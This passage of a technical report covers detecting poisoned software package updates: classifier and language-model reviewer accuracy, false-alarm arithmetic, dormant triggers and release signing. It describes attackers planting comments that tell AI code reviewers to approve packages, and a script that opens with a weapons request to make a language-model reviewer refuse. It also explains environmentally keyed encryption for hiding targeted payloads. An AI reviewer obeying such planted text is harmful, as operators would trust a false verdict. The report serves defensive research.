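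Developers can train a classifier instead of writing the rules themselves. They describe each package as a list of numbers, train a statistical model on packages already labelled malicious or harmless, and use the model to score new packages. In *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025), these numbers included how often a package used each of 215 sensitive functions and how random its text looked, since encoded or encrypted text looks more random than ordinary code. The user chooses the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless packages.

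Classifiers can miss new malware that doesn't resemble the malware in their training data. One model in the npm study, a decision tree from a system called SAP, caught 87 per cent of the malicious packages published in 2021 but only 39 per cent of those from 2023. The later malware was simpler, with fewer calls to sensitive functions and less disguise, so its measured features looked like those of ordinary code. Attackers can also evade classifiers by deliberately disguising their code. When Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, detection by their best model fell from 95 to 24 per cent. Training the model on rewritten examples raised detection to 87 per cent, but only against the same kinds of rewriting.

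Poisoned updates are probably even harder to detect in large libraries when a classifier relies on counts of features such as network calls. One more call hardly changes the count in a library that already makes hundreds, but it stands out in a package of 200 lines. None of these studies measured the effect, but it follows from how such classifiers represent a package.

Language-model reviewers receive source code with instructions to look for malicious behaviour, and return a verdict with an explanation. Their accuracy depends heavily on what else they receive. The npm study compared two systems that ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which prompted the model to judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions, caught 44 per cent of the malware. IntelGuard caught 94 per cent by first searching a collection distilled from more than 8,000 threat reports and giving the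 model similar known cases. SocketAI's self-criticism step had led the model to reverse correct verdicts. The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so Socket's commercial service may perform better.

In CHASE, one model plans the investigation, a second decodes disguised text, and a third looks up web addresses. Ordinary programs handle tasks that require exact results, such as calculating hashes, because models tend to garble long random strings. The median analysis took about four and a half minutes, compared with a few seconds for GuardDog, so Toda and Mori propose using CHASE only on packages that a faster scanner has already flagged. CHASE's two false alarms show a typical mistake, which is classing insecure code as malicious. In one, the package executed a file to get its own version number, which is poor practice and a security risk but not malicious.

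Language models can also mistake harmless code for malicious code when it has been scrambled. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 alone raised 637 false alarms on roughly a thousand harmless Python packages that had been scrambled by a program. Their system, PyGuard, added a store of known behaviour patterns to the same model and reduced the false alarms to 25.

A reviewer may also miss malicious code because it never opens the file that contains it. SocketAI read at most 20 files per package. CHASE read the installation script, the file that Python runs on import, and whatever that file imports. That is a sensible choice for most malware, but the LiteLLM attackers put their code in startup files and in the gateway's server file. CHASE, as Toda and Mori configured it, would probably not have opened any of these files.

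### Reported detection and false-alarm rates

Four evaluations from 2025 and 2026 tested these methods. The npm benchmark has 6,420 malicious versions of 4,286 packages, nearly all published from 2021 to 2025, and 7,288 popular packages as harmless examples. Montaruli and colleagues tested their classifier on about 92,000 releases, of which 216 were malicious. These were nearly all the releases uploaded to PyPI with source code during 37 days in spring 2025. PyGuard's main test used 2,363 malicious and 2,394 harmless Python packages, and a second test used about 2,100 newer ones. CHASE's test used 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. The npm false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published results and the size of the test set.

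| Detector | Method | Test | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj | Static rules | npm benchmark | 98.7% | 86% |
| GuardDog | Static rules | npm benchmark | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| Packj with tracing | Sandbox | npm benchmark | 95.5% | 64% |
| SAP decision tree | Learned | npm benchmark | 65.6% | 0.07% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt | Language model | npm benchmark | 44.4% | 0.7% |
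| IntelGuard | Language model with known cases | npm benchmark | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, looser setting | Learned | Live PyPI releases | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, stricter setting | Learned | Live PyPI releases | 42.6% | 0.09% |
| PyGuard | Language model with known patterns | Main PyPI test | 99.1% | About 0.1% |
| PyGuard | Language model with known patterns | Newer PyPI packages | 94.1% | 0.5% |
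| CHASE | Several language models | PyPI test | 98.4% | 0.08% |

The tests differ too much for the rows to give a fair ranking of the tools. All four evaluations included GuardDog. It caught 90 per cent of the npm malware, 94 per cent in PyGuard's main test and 68 per cent of the newer packages there. In the CHASE test it caught 85 per cent and flagged 8 per cent of the harmless packages. When Montaruli and colleagues limited every tool to false alarms on at most 1 per cent of harmless packages, GuardDog caught under 7 per cent of the malicious ones.

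Malware is also harder to detect in live uploads than in curated datasets. Before Montaruli and colleagues retrained their model on real uploads, it caught 95 per cent of the malware in a standard research dataset but 69 per cent in an earlier stream of PyPI releases, at the same false-alarm rate. The figures for PyGuard and CHASE come from the systems' own developers and from curated datasets, so a similar drop on live uploads would be unsurprising. However, both systems use language models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models might offset some of the drop.

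These tests were too small to measure very low false-alarm rates precisely. CHASE raised 2 false alarms on 2,475 harmless packages, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent for the true rate. Where the true rate falls in that range decides whether a registry could use the tool, as the calculation below shows.

### Few poisoned updates in the test sets

None of these evaluations separately reports how well a detector recognises poisoned updates of genuine packages. Most of their malicious examples were probably malicious from the first release, as most malware in the registries is. The npm benchmark includes known compromises of genuine packages, but Guo and colleagues do not give their share or the detection rate for them. Ryan and colleagues note that Datadog's collection of malicious packages, one of the benchmark's sources, marks which packages were compromised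 and which were created as malware, so a partial breakdown is already possible.

The harmless examples were also single versions of packages. For the npm benchmark, the researchers took the latest version of each popular package. PyGuard's developers took one random version of each, reasoning that versions of a package differ little. This is reasonable for separating malicious packages from harmless ones, but it leaves out the previous version, which an operator has when an update arrives. The npm study also lists several tools that compare versions, including the one by Froh and colleagues, but its researchers could not test them because they are not publicly available.

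PyGuard's strongest result outside a laboratory also comes from new packages. Over three months in 2024, it scanned 8,249 of them on PyPI and flagged 233. PyPI confirmed that 219 of these were malicious, and the main databases had not yet listed them. This is good evidence that such tools can find unreported malware, but it doesn't show how well they would detect a few malicious lines in a large, respected library.

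The location of the malicious code also differs. In Ryan and colleagues' sample, 86 per cent of the malicious indicators were in the script that Python runs when it builds a package from source. Installing a wheel skips that script, so an attacker who poisons a wheel has to put the code elsewhere. Attackers may already be moving away from that script, since only 38 per cent of the 92 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues found in 2025 at their stricter setting had the malicious code there.

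In the trial closest to an operator's position, Montaruli and colleagues followed 584 Python packages that a large software company used in some of its products, and scanned all 1,596 releases over the same 37 days. They chose a setting that had caught about 90 per cent of malware on PyPI, and it raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. None of the packages was attacked in that time, so the trial could measure the number of false alarms but not how well the scanner would detect an attack.

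### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but poisoned updates are so rare that nearly every alarm at that rate is false. Let p be the share of releases that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned releases that the detector catches and f the share of legitimate releases that it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is then

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 release in 100,000 is poisoned and that the detector catches 95 per cent of poisoned releases. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 100,000 releases produce about 1,000 false alarms and on average 0.95 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, there are about 10 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 12 is real. Improving detection from 95 to 100 per cent would hardly change either figure. As long as most alarms are false, each tenfold cut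 in the false-alarm rate makes an alarm nearly ten times as likely to be real.

Measured rates give similar results. If IntelGuard detected poisoned updates as well as it detected the malware in the npm benchmark, about 1 in 1,600 of its alarms would be real. On the same assumption, the figure would be about 1 in 210 for Montaruli and colleagues' classifier at its stricter setting, which would miss more than half of the attacks. It would be about 1 in 80 for CHASE, if its false-alarm rate held up in a larger test.

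Published precision figures look much better because the tests contain a far higher share of malicious packages than a registry does. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. GuardDog's was 97 per cent on the npm benchmark, where nearly half of the packages were malicious. On PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues found about 1 malicious release in 425, counting malware of every kind. Because malicious releases were so rare, only about half of their classifier's alarms at the stricter setting were real. Poisoned updates are a small part of that malware, so an operator who installs only updates of established packages faces a much lower rate of malicious releases than the registry does.

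Registries can handle very few false alarms. Vu and colleagues (2023) interviewed PyPI's maintainers for *Bad Snakes*, which Montaruli and colleagues cite for the figures that maintainers had about 20 minutes a week to review alarms and that each alarm took about a minute. PyPI started scanning uploads for malware in 2020 and gave up two years later because the scans raised too many false alarms.

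About 17,400 releases a week reached PyPI during the 37-day test, so maintainers could check a week's alarms in those 20 minutes only if the scanner flagged no more than about 0.11 per cent of releases, or 20 alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 174 alarms a week, which would take nearly three hours to check, while a rate of 0.01 per cent would produce fewer than two.

Montaruli and colleagues conclude that their stricter setting fits the time maintainers have, because it produced about 15 false alarms a week. But maintainers would also have to check the real alarms, since they cannot tell them apart from the false ones beforehand. The classifier raised about 33 alarms a week in total, somewhat more than maintainers have time to check. A minute is also very short for judging an alarm about a large library, where the suspicious line may be one of many that open a connection.

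A company follows fewer packages and can spend more time on each alarm. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000, however, the company in the trial would meet a poisoned release only about once in six years and would review about 2,900 false alarms in between. The reviews would take only a few minutes a day. The greater danger is that reviewers will have learned to dismiss alarms by the time a real one comes.

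Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if their mistakes were independent. On the npm benchmark, GuardDog flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless packages and IntelGuard 1.5 per cent. With independent mistakes, both would flag about 0.04 per cent of them. The published results imply 0.4 per cent, about eleven times as many, presumably because both detectors react to the same ambiguous code. Requiring both to agree also lowered the detection rate to 86 per cent. A second check helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a missing source tag or a startup file that no earlier version had.

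### What undecidability rules out

Better tools will reduce these errors, but no tool can eliminate them. Fred Cohen, who gave computer viruses their first formal treatment in the 1980s, showed this by contradiction. Suppose a detector D always gives an answer and is always right. A programmer can write a program P that runs a copy of D on P itself, does nothing if D returns "malicious", and attacks if D returns "harmless". Either way D is wrong about P, so no such detector exists.

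P is an artificial case, but Henry Rice had already proved a more general result in 1953. Some properties concern what a program does rather than how it is written, such as whether it sends the user's keys to a stranger. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have it or none do.

No general method can decide without error whether a package steals the user's keys. A package could run any program Q that is isolated and affects nothing outside itself, then steal the keys only after Q finishes. A perfect detector of key theft could therefore determine whether any such Q ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method solves it. A real computer has finite memory, so a solution exists in principle, but checking every state of the machine would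 take far too long to be useful.

The theorem rules out only a detector that works on all possible programs, always gives an answer, never misses malware and never raises a false alarm. Dropping any one of these requirements makes the task possible. A checker can reject every program it cannot prove safe, which blocks all malware but also a good deal of useful software. It can return "don't know" and pass the case to a person. It can also accept only simple programs for which a proof is feasible.

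The theorem does not apply to questions about a package's text or files. A program can always determine whether a wheel contains a new startup file or whether an update adds a dependency. An operator can also block a package's actions without predicting them, because an operating system can refuse a connection when a program requests it. The permission system of Ferreira and colleagues works on the same principle.

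Undecidability also explains very little of the error in the evaluations. According to Guo and colleagues, 80 per cent of the npm malware used no evasion technique, yet several detectors missed a third or more of it. The main difficulty was inferring the purpose of readable code. Some of what an inspector needs to know isn't in the code. For example, whether a program that uploads a folder of documents is a backup tool or spyware depends on whether the user asked for a backup.

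### AI-written packages and AI reviewers

Generative AI removes some of the clues that inspectors used to rely on. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published on July 29, 2026, attributes compromises of the npm packages axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto to one group linked to North Korea. The Insider's *Amazon связала взломы популярных библиотек с открытым кодом с конкретной северокорейской группировкой* reports that Amazon has moderate confidence in this attribution, which rests on similar methods and shared server addresses. The attackers tricked maintainers into giving up access to their accounts and then published updates in their names.

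Many malicious packages used to be recognisable by their clumsy language, thin documentation and obviously copied code. According to The Insider's summary, Amazon believes an attacker can now generate thousands of lines of coherent code, with a convincing description, a plausible change history and invented developers. Amazon also describes attackers who register package names that AI coding assistants have made up, then wait for a developer to install one. In August, ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) described a campaign of nearly 800 packages with lookalike names and, reportedly, AI-written descriptions.

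All of this mainly helps attackers who publish new packages. A poisoned update comes with the project's real documentation, history and developers, so the attacker doesn't need to fake them. Generated code could help hide a few malicious lines among many plausible changes in the project's own style. That would make a comparison between versions longer and more tedious to read, but a new startup file or a new address would still appear in it.

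Amazon also describes a more direct threat to updates. Attackers increasingly split the malicious steps between several packages that each look harmless. One stores encrypted data disguised as a settings file, a second contains the code to decrypt it, and a third loads the result and runs it. Scanners that examine one package at a time cover only part of the attack. PyGuard's errors suggest this is a real weakness. Of the 19 malicious packages it missed in its main test, 8 contained no malicious code themselves and only imported a package that did. To catch such an attack, an inspector has to examine the new version together with all its new dependencies.

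Amazon also expects attackers to write instructions for AI reviewers. Attackers could use a comment or description to instruct the reviewer to treat the package as safe, and a language model might comply because it receives the attacker's text and its own instructions in the same input. The Insider presents this as a prediction, not something Amazon had already seen, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, likewise writes only that hidden text could sway a reviewer. However, AWS states that attackers are beginning to probe AI-based code systems.

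It is unclear how well current language-model reviewers would resist instructions hidden in code. The npm study's eight categories of evasion do not include such instructions. PyGuard's tests covered only scrambled code, and Toda and Mori left attacks on CHASE to future work. GuardDog and other rule-based scanners cannot follow instructions in comments, which is one reason to keep them alongside a language model. Hidden instructions could also expose the attacker, because a comment telling a reviewer to approve the code has no legitimate purpose and would show up in a comparison with the previous version.

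## Why malicious code stays silent until triggered

Seeing nothing unusual in a test is weak evidence that an update is safe. If an operator installs gateway 1.4.3 on a spare machine and watches it for an hour, the malicious code may not have run yet. It may also have run and stopped because the machine did not meet some condition, or finished without any effect a person would notice.

Credential theft rarely has a noticeable effect. Copying a key leaves the original in place, sending it takes a fraction of a second, and the application keeps working. The LiteLLM release of October 2026 collected credentials as soon as Python started. Malware like this has already acted by the time anyone starts looking, so the phrase "undetected until triggered" does not fit it.

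A malicious package can go unnoticed for different reasons on different machines. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes jeilyfish, a lookalike of the Python package jellyfish that stayed on PyPI from December 2018 to December 2019. It downloaded a script that stole SSH and GPG keys from Windows machines, and could do so for a year without anyone reporting it. On other systems, there was probably no theft to notice.

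A tester can make dormant code run by using the software, and can sometimes meet the code's trigger condition by changing the machine. But if the code steals data without visible effects, the tester can detect the theft only from a record of the files the program read and the addresses it contacted.

### Malware that waited for ordinary use

On September 23, 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of two packages from MemTensor, the developer of MemOS. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes MemOS as an open-source memory framework for language models and AI agents. The packages were the Python library MemoryOS and an npm plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Both poisoned versions contained sckit, a program that steals credentials and has code to copy itself into other packages,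 which makes it a potential worm.

sckit started when the packages were used, not when they were installed. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the plugin launched it when OpenClaw's gateway started and whenever the agent recalled a memory. The Python library launched it on import. npm's option to ignore install scripts blocks a common kind of malware, but Antipov (2026) points out in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that it did not stop sckit. A scanner that checked only install scripts could also have missed it.

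The published accounts mention no further condition. A tester who started OpenClaw with the plugin, or ran a one-line Python program that imported the library, would have triggered sckit, but would still have had to watch for the theft because the plugin kept working normally. During each recall, the plugin passed the user's prompt and the environment variables, including any API keys in them, to the malicious program. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* advises users to treat any secret they typed into a prompt as compromised.

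The plugin's poisoned versions (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) alternated with clean ones (0.1.22 and 0.1.24). A thorough test of 0.1.24 would correctly have found no malware, but it would not have protected an operator whose installer fetched 0.1.25 next. Antipov reports that the poisoned versions had disappeared from npm by September 28. The security firm Aikido, which detected the campaign, had found no public repository that the worm had spread to.

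Another malicious npm package found that month also kept its loader out of the install scripts, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). The technique is not new. Ohm and colleagues collected 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 43 per cent acted only when a program used them, 56 per cent started during installation, and 1 per cent started when someone ran the package's own tests.

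### What can serve as a trigger

A trigger is the condition that must hold before malicious code acts. The simplest is a delay. In February 2026, researchers found 19 lookalike npm packages from a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. These packages stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds but delayed a second stage, which searched password managers and spread the malware to other projects. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) gives the delay as 48 hours plus up to 48 more, varying by machine.

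Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware skipped the delay on automated build and test services such as GitHub Actions. This is probably because machines on these services often exist for only a few minutes, so malware that waited two days there would never act.

Fixed calendar dates seem to be rarer as triggers. In November 2025, Socket described a group of packages on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Some of the packages contained destructive code set to start on particular dates in 2027 and 2028.

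Other triggers depend on which machine the code is running on. CanisterWorm, an npm worm from March 2026, installed without error on every system, but Aikido found that its backdoor activated only on Linux machines with systemd, which manages background services on most Linux systems. Another worm, ChainDrop, exited on machines set to Russian, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Ryan and colleagues note that attackers also restrict code to one operating system because it would cause errors on the others, so such checks do not always serve to hide the malware.

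Malicious code can also wait for an instruction that its author has not sent yet. CanisterWorm's backdoor regularly checked an application on a blockchain network for a program to run. When researchers examined it, the application returned only a link to a music video, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. The attackers could replace the link at any time without changing the installed packages. The October LiteLLM malware similarly checked a file on GitHub every hour.

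The SANDWORM_MODE attackers also published four packages with no malicious features, presumably meaning to add some in a later update. Before such an update, neither testing the packages nor reading their code closely could have found anything wrong.

In one recent case, the victim's response could trigger the malicious code. On October 8, 2026, researchers found a poisoned release of a package from Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents in isolated environments. The malware monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and if the victim revoked one, it could run code designed to erase the victim's home directory, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). A victim therefore has reason to isolate an infected machine before revoking the stolen tokens.

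The table lists what a tester would need to set off each type. The text below describes the event-stream, SolarWinds and xz attacks in detail.

| Trigger | Example | What a tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | SANDWORM_MODE | A test longer than the delay, or a clock moved forward during the test |
| Calendar date | The NuGet packages | The date, or a clock set far enough ahead |
| Identity of the host | CanisterWorm, SolarWinds | A machine with the right operating system, language or network |
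| Identity of the application | event-stream | The targeted application, built as its developers build it |
| Secret input | xz | A secret that only the attacker has |
| Instruction fetched later | CanisterWorm | The instruction, which may not exist yet |

### Code encrypted under a property of its target

If a program contains the line "if the host name is X, do Y", anyone who reads it learns both the target and the attack. Riordan and Schneier (1998) described how to hide both in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*. They intended the method for programs that travel through networks their owner does not trust, such as one that searches a patent database without revealing the inventor's idea to the database's owner. They also recognised that someone could use it for a virus aimed at a single company.

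The method takes the encryption key from the target itself. Let N be some property of the target, such as the name of a machine on its internal network. Let H be a one-way function, meaning that H(N) is easy to compute from N but nobody can feasibly work back from H(N) to N. The attacker computes two values,

K = H(N) and M = H(H(N))

then encrypts the malicious code with K. The package contains the encrypted code and M, but neither N nor K. On each machine, the program takes every value x that it finds in the chosen place, for example every machine name on the local network, and computes H(H(x)). If the result equals M, then H(x) is the key, and the program can decrypt the code and run it. On any other machine the code remains a block of random-looking bytes.

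An analyst who has the whole package still cannot read the malicious code, because M does not reveal K. Forcing the program past the comparison does not help, since it would then try to decrypt the code with the wrong key. With an ordinary condition, the malicious code is readable in the file, and only the decision to run it depends on the machine.

An analyst can try to guess N by computing H(H(x)) for every plausible x and checking whether any result equals M. If N is one of a few million public names, this takes an ordinary computer seconds. To make guessing harder, Riordan and Schneier proposed deriving the key from several properties at once, such as the names of three machines on the same network. A network with 1,000 machines has a billion ordered triples of names, which a program running inside it can search. An outsider who must consider a billion names worldwide would have 10²⁷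 triples to try, which would take about 30 million years at a trillion guesses a second.

Dates make poor encryption keys because a century has only about 36,500 days, and an analyst can quickly try them all. Riordan and Schneier therefore made their time-based schemes depend on an outside server that releases the missing part of the key only at the set time. Without such a server, an analyst who has the package can always find out what a date trigger will do.

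### event-stream, SolarWinds and xz

In 2018, the developer of event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, gave control of it to a volunteer who had asked to maintain it. About 1,600 other packages used event-stream, according to Ohm and colleagues, and it averaged 1.5 million downloads a week. The new maintainer added a small dependency called flatmap-stream, and a later version of it contained encrypted code.

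The decryption key was the short description of the application using the package, and only the description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, worked. The decrypted code checked whether Copay's developers were building a version for release and, if so, inserted more code into the app. This code ran on customers' devices and stole the keys to wallets that held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. On other developers' machines, the decryption failed, the package suppressed the error, and event-stream worked as usual. The decryption key was weak by Riordan and Schneier's standard because npm publishes the descriptions of its packages, so anyone who suspected the code could try each one.

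SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Between March and June 2020, the company distributed Orion updates containing a backdoor that attackers had inserted during the build. According to an analysis the security firm FireEye published that December, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. It then checked whether the machine was on the network of an organisation other than SolarWinds, and whether certain analysis tools were running.

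A machine that passed these checks sent an encoded form of its network's name to the attackers in what looked like a routine address lookup. Their reply determined whether the backdoor continued or shut down. About 18,000 customers installed a poisoned update, but by the US government's later count, the attackers went on to exploit only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. For the other customers, Orion monitored the network as before, and the backdoor did little more than make these lookups.

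xz is compression software included in most Linux systems. In February and March 2024, a maintainer who had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust released two versions containing a backdoor. The malicious build steps took effect only when someone built xz for 64-bit Linux on Intel-compatible processors, as a package in one of the two most common formats. The backdoor in the resulting library activated only inside sshd, the program that accepts remote logins, and stayed inactive under common debugging settings.

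When a client tried to log in to an affected machine, the backdoor examined the client's key. If the key contained a command signed with the attacker's private key, sshd ran the command. Otherwise the login continued normally but took about half a second longer. An engineer found the backdoor while investigating this delay. A tester could have made a million login attempts without triggering the backdoor, because forging the signature is infeasible.

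### Why repeated tests miss a trigger

Suppose that a random test run meets the condition with probability p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a probability p = 0.001 of setting off the trigger, the chance that n = 100 runs all stay quiet is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. A hundred quiet runs therefore reduce the odds that a release contains such a trigger by only about a tenth. A tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of setting it off.

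Suppose the condition that triggers the malicious code is met in about one run in 1,000. A laboratory can test the release carefully, find nothing, and later learn that users have been robbed. If 100,000 machines install the release and each runs it once, about 100 of them will trigger the code.

Real test runs are often not independent, which makes repetition even less useful. *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes PyLocky, Python ransomware that checks how much memory the machine has. If the machine has less than 4 gigabytes, PyLocky sleeps for 9,999 seconds, nearly three hours, before doing anything else. Test machines often have little memory because that keeps them cheap. In a sandbox with 2 gigabytes, a hundred ten-minute tests would all miss PyLocky, but a single test with at least 4 gigabytes would get past the check.

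A delay also makes the length of a test matter more than the number of tests. Any test of the SANDWORM_MODE packages that ended within 48 hours would miss the second stage, unless the test machine looked like an automated build service. If the additional delay was equally likely to be any length up to 48 hours, a test that ended after 72 hours would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the second stage. The chance that five such tests on different machines would all miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

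If the code triggers on a fixed date, p is zero until then, so any number of runs with a correct clock will all miss the trigger. The tester can move the clock forward, but has to guess how far. When Socket described the NuGet trigger dates, the first was nearly two years away.

### How common conditional execution is

In the collection by Ohm and colleagues, 41 per cent of the packages checked a condition before going further. About half of the npm packages did this, while most packages from PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, ran unconditionally. Packages checked the operating system, whether an application was in production use, whether another package was present, or whether a certain domain name existed. Two packages looked up a domain and stopped if the answer was empty or an unusable address, which could happen in a sandbox without a real network connection.

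The 41 per cent is a share of packages, not of attackers. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of the 174 packages belonged to groups with shared code or dependencies, and the largest group had 36 members. If the packages in that group all made the same check, or all lacked one, a single attacker's choice determined the result for about a fifth of the collection.

Newer studies give lower figures. *FV8* (2024), which presents a modified JavaScript engine, found at least one evasion technique in 1,443 of 9,899 malicious npm packages, or about 15 per cent. The techniques included checking whether a folder existed, whether the code had permission to write files, and whether a particular network address responded. The share was similar in the npm benchmark by Guo and colleagues, where a fifth of malicious versions used evasion.

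The studies counted different things, so these figures do not establish that conditional execution has become less common. Ohm and colleagues count a simple operating-system check as a condition, but other studies might not count it as evasion, and the npm benchmark's eight kinds of evasion are not all triggers. All three collections also contain only malware that somebody found. A package still waiting for its trigger is less likely to be found, so the true share of malware that executes conditionally may be higher.

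Attackers have had little reason to use triggers. Guo and colleagues attribute the lack of evasion to the absence of compulsory scanning before publication. Stricter scanning could change this, but scanning has not yet forced attackers to adapt. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a worm researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in September.

Malware that does check its surroundings is harder to detect. The tools that Guo and colleagues tested caught, on average, 52 per cent of packages that checked their environment and 53 per cent of those that tried to prevent analysis. Two of the trained classifiers caught only 5 per cent of the second group.

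### What waiting costs the attacker

A narrow trigger protects malware by limiting it to a small share of its potential victims. The event-stream attackers reached a package with 1.5 million weekly downloads but could rob only the owners of large balances in one wallet. This suited a thief seeking a few large sums, but someone collecting cloud credentials wants to reach as many machines as possible. Waiting also gives defenders time to remove the malware. Someone who removed a SANDWORM_MODE package within two days would have lost the keys taken in the first seconds but escaped the delayed second stage. The poisoned LiteLLM versions were removed from PyPI within three hours, so immediate theft was probably more profitable than waiting.

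A trigger also has to be somewhere in the code, so a reader can find it without meeting its conditions. The NuGet packages contained their trigger dates, so readers could learn what the packages would do without waiting until 2027. Reading the code can also make a trigger testable. After the xz backdoor was discovered, a researcher replaced the attacker's public key in the library with his own, which let him trigger the backdoor in a laboratory.

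Software can do part of this reading by running code whether or not its conditions are met. PyFEX, a modified Python interpreter built by Wang and colleagues, follows both branches of each conditional. For PyLocky, it would run the code for machines with enough memory as well as the code for those with too little. If the program fails because the attacker's server is offline, PyFEX supplies an artificial reply and continues. It also calls functions that the program never used, so it can expose code that an ordinary import test would not run.

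Over 90 days, a detector based on PyFEX found 212 previously unreported malicious packages on PyPI, which together had been downloaded more than 91,000 times. Wang and colleagues do not attribute all of these finds to hidden triggers, so although the count shows that the detector is useful, it doesn't measure how many triggers the detector defeated.

If an attacker has encrypted the code with a key derived from a property of the target, PyFEX can reach the decryption step by following both branches, but without the key it will get only random bytes. Nor can an artificial reply reveal what an attacker's server will send next month. A reviewer can still see the steps before decryption, and very few honest libraries hash the names of nearby machines, use the result to decrypt a block of data and then execute it.

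Attackers can make this evidence harder to notice. The xz attacker hid the backdoor in files that looked like damaged samples for testing the compression software, and a reviewer would expect such files to be unreadable. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud 'Hades' variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes malware from 2026 that in some releases started from a compiled extension, so scanning the package's Python files would not reveal it. Its main script began with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, apparently to make a language-model reviewer refuse to analyse the file. Pattern-matching rules still worked on the script, but they would not work on a trigger in a model's weights, which contain no written condition to match.

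An operator can also limit what a package can do when its trigger fires, for example with the permission system of Ferreira and colleagues. *NodeShield* (2025) presents another such system for JavaScript applications and reports that it stopped 98.5 per cent of the real supply chain attacks tested. The paper also applies the system to the Copay attack. Such limits protect a gateway less, because it needs most of the access that a thief would use.

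## What a signed release proves

Inspecting an update or running it on a test machine can miss malicious code that is well disguised or has a narrow trigger. A signature is evidence of where a file came from. When gateway 1.4.3 arrives, a signature can show that the gateway's own release pipeline produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the people who controlled the pipeline that day intended.

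### From a private key to a public log

A digital signature depends on two keys that a program generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. To sign a wheel, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key:

signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

Anyone who has the file and the public key can then compute

Verify(public key, H(file), signature)

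A signature check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed a file with the same hash as the downloaded file, so it fails if anyone has altered the file since then.

Checking a signature does not show who owns the key. An operator has to learn from another source that the public key belongs to the gateway's maintainers and not to a stranger using their name, and the maintainers have to guard the private key for years. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system that left both problems to its users. PyPI (2024) reviewed those signatures and found many that neither the registry nor users could verify.

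Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets projects sign releases without long-lived keys. If the gateway's pipeline runs on GitHub Actions, it requests an identity token from GitHub when it builds 1.4.3. The token is a short signed message containing the run's repository, workflow file (the pipeline's instructions), branch or tag, and commit. It follows the OpenID Connect (OIDC) web standard. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows every detail in a token still cannot forge one, because only the key of the identity provider, here GitHub, can sign it.

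The pipeline then generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow in that repository and expires after about ten minutes. The pipeline signs a statement containing the wheel's hash, then deletes the private key so that an attacker who breaks in later can't steal it.

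Finally, the signature and certificate go into a public log with the time of entry. The certificate will have expired long before most people install the wheel, so a verifier uses the logged time to check that the signature was made during the few minutes when the certificate was valid. The log is a tree of hashes to which its operators can only add entries. If they removed or changed an old one, the hash at the top would no longer match the copies that outsiders keep. Proving that a log of n entries contains a particular one takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a log with a billion entries.

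The log accepts any properly signed entry, including an attacker's, but nobody can use the gateway's identity there in secret, so the gateway's maintainers can watch for entries they did not make. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, the log would also help expose tampering if attackers compromised the registry itself.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

Trusted publishing uses the same identity tokens to control who may upload. A maintainer registers a pipeline with the registry once. For a pipeline on GitHub, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says to enter the owner, the repository, the workflow filename, and an environment (a named group of settings that can include its own approval rules). When the workflow runs, it sends its token to the registry, which checks the token against the registration and returns an upload credential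 that expires within minutes.

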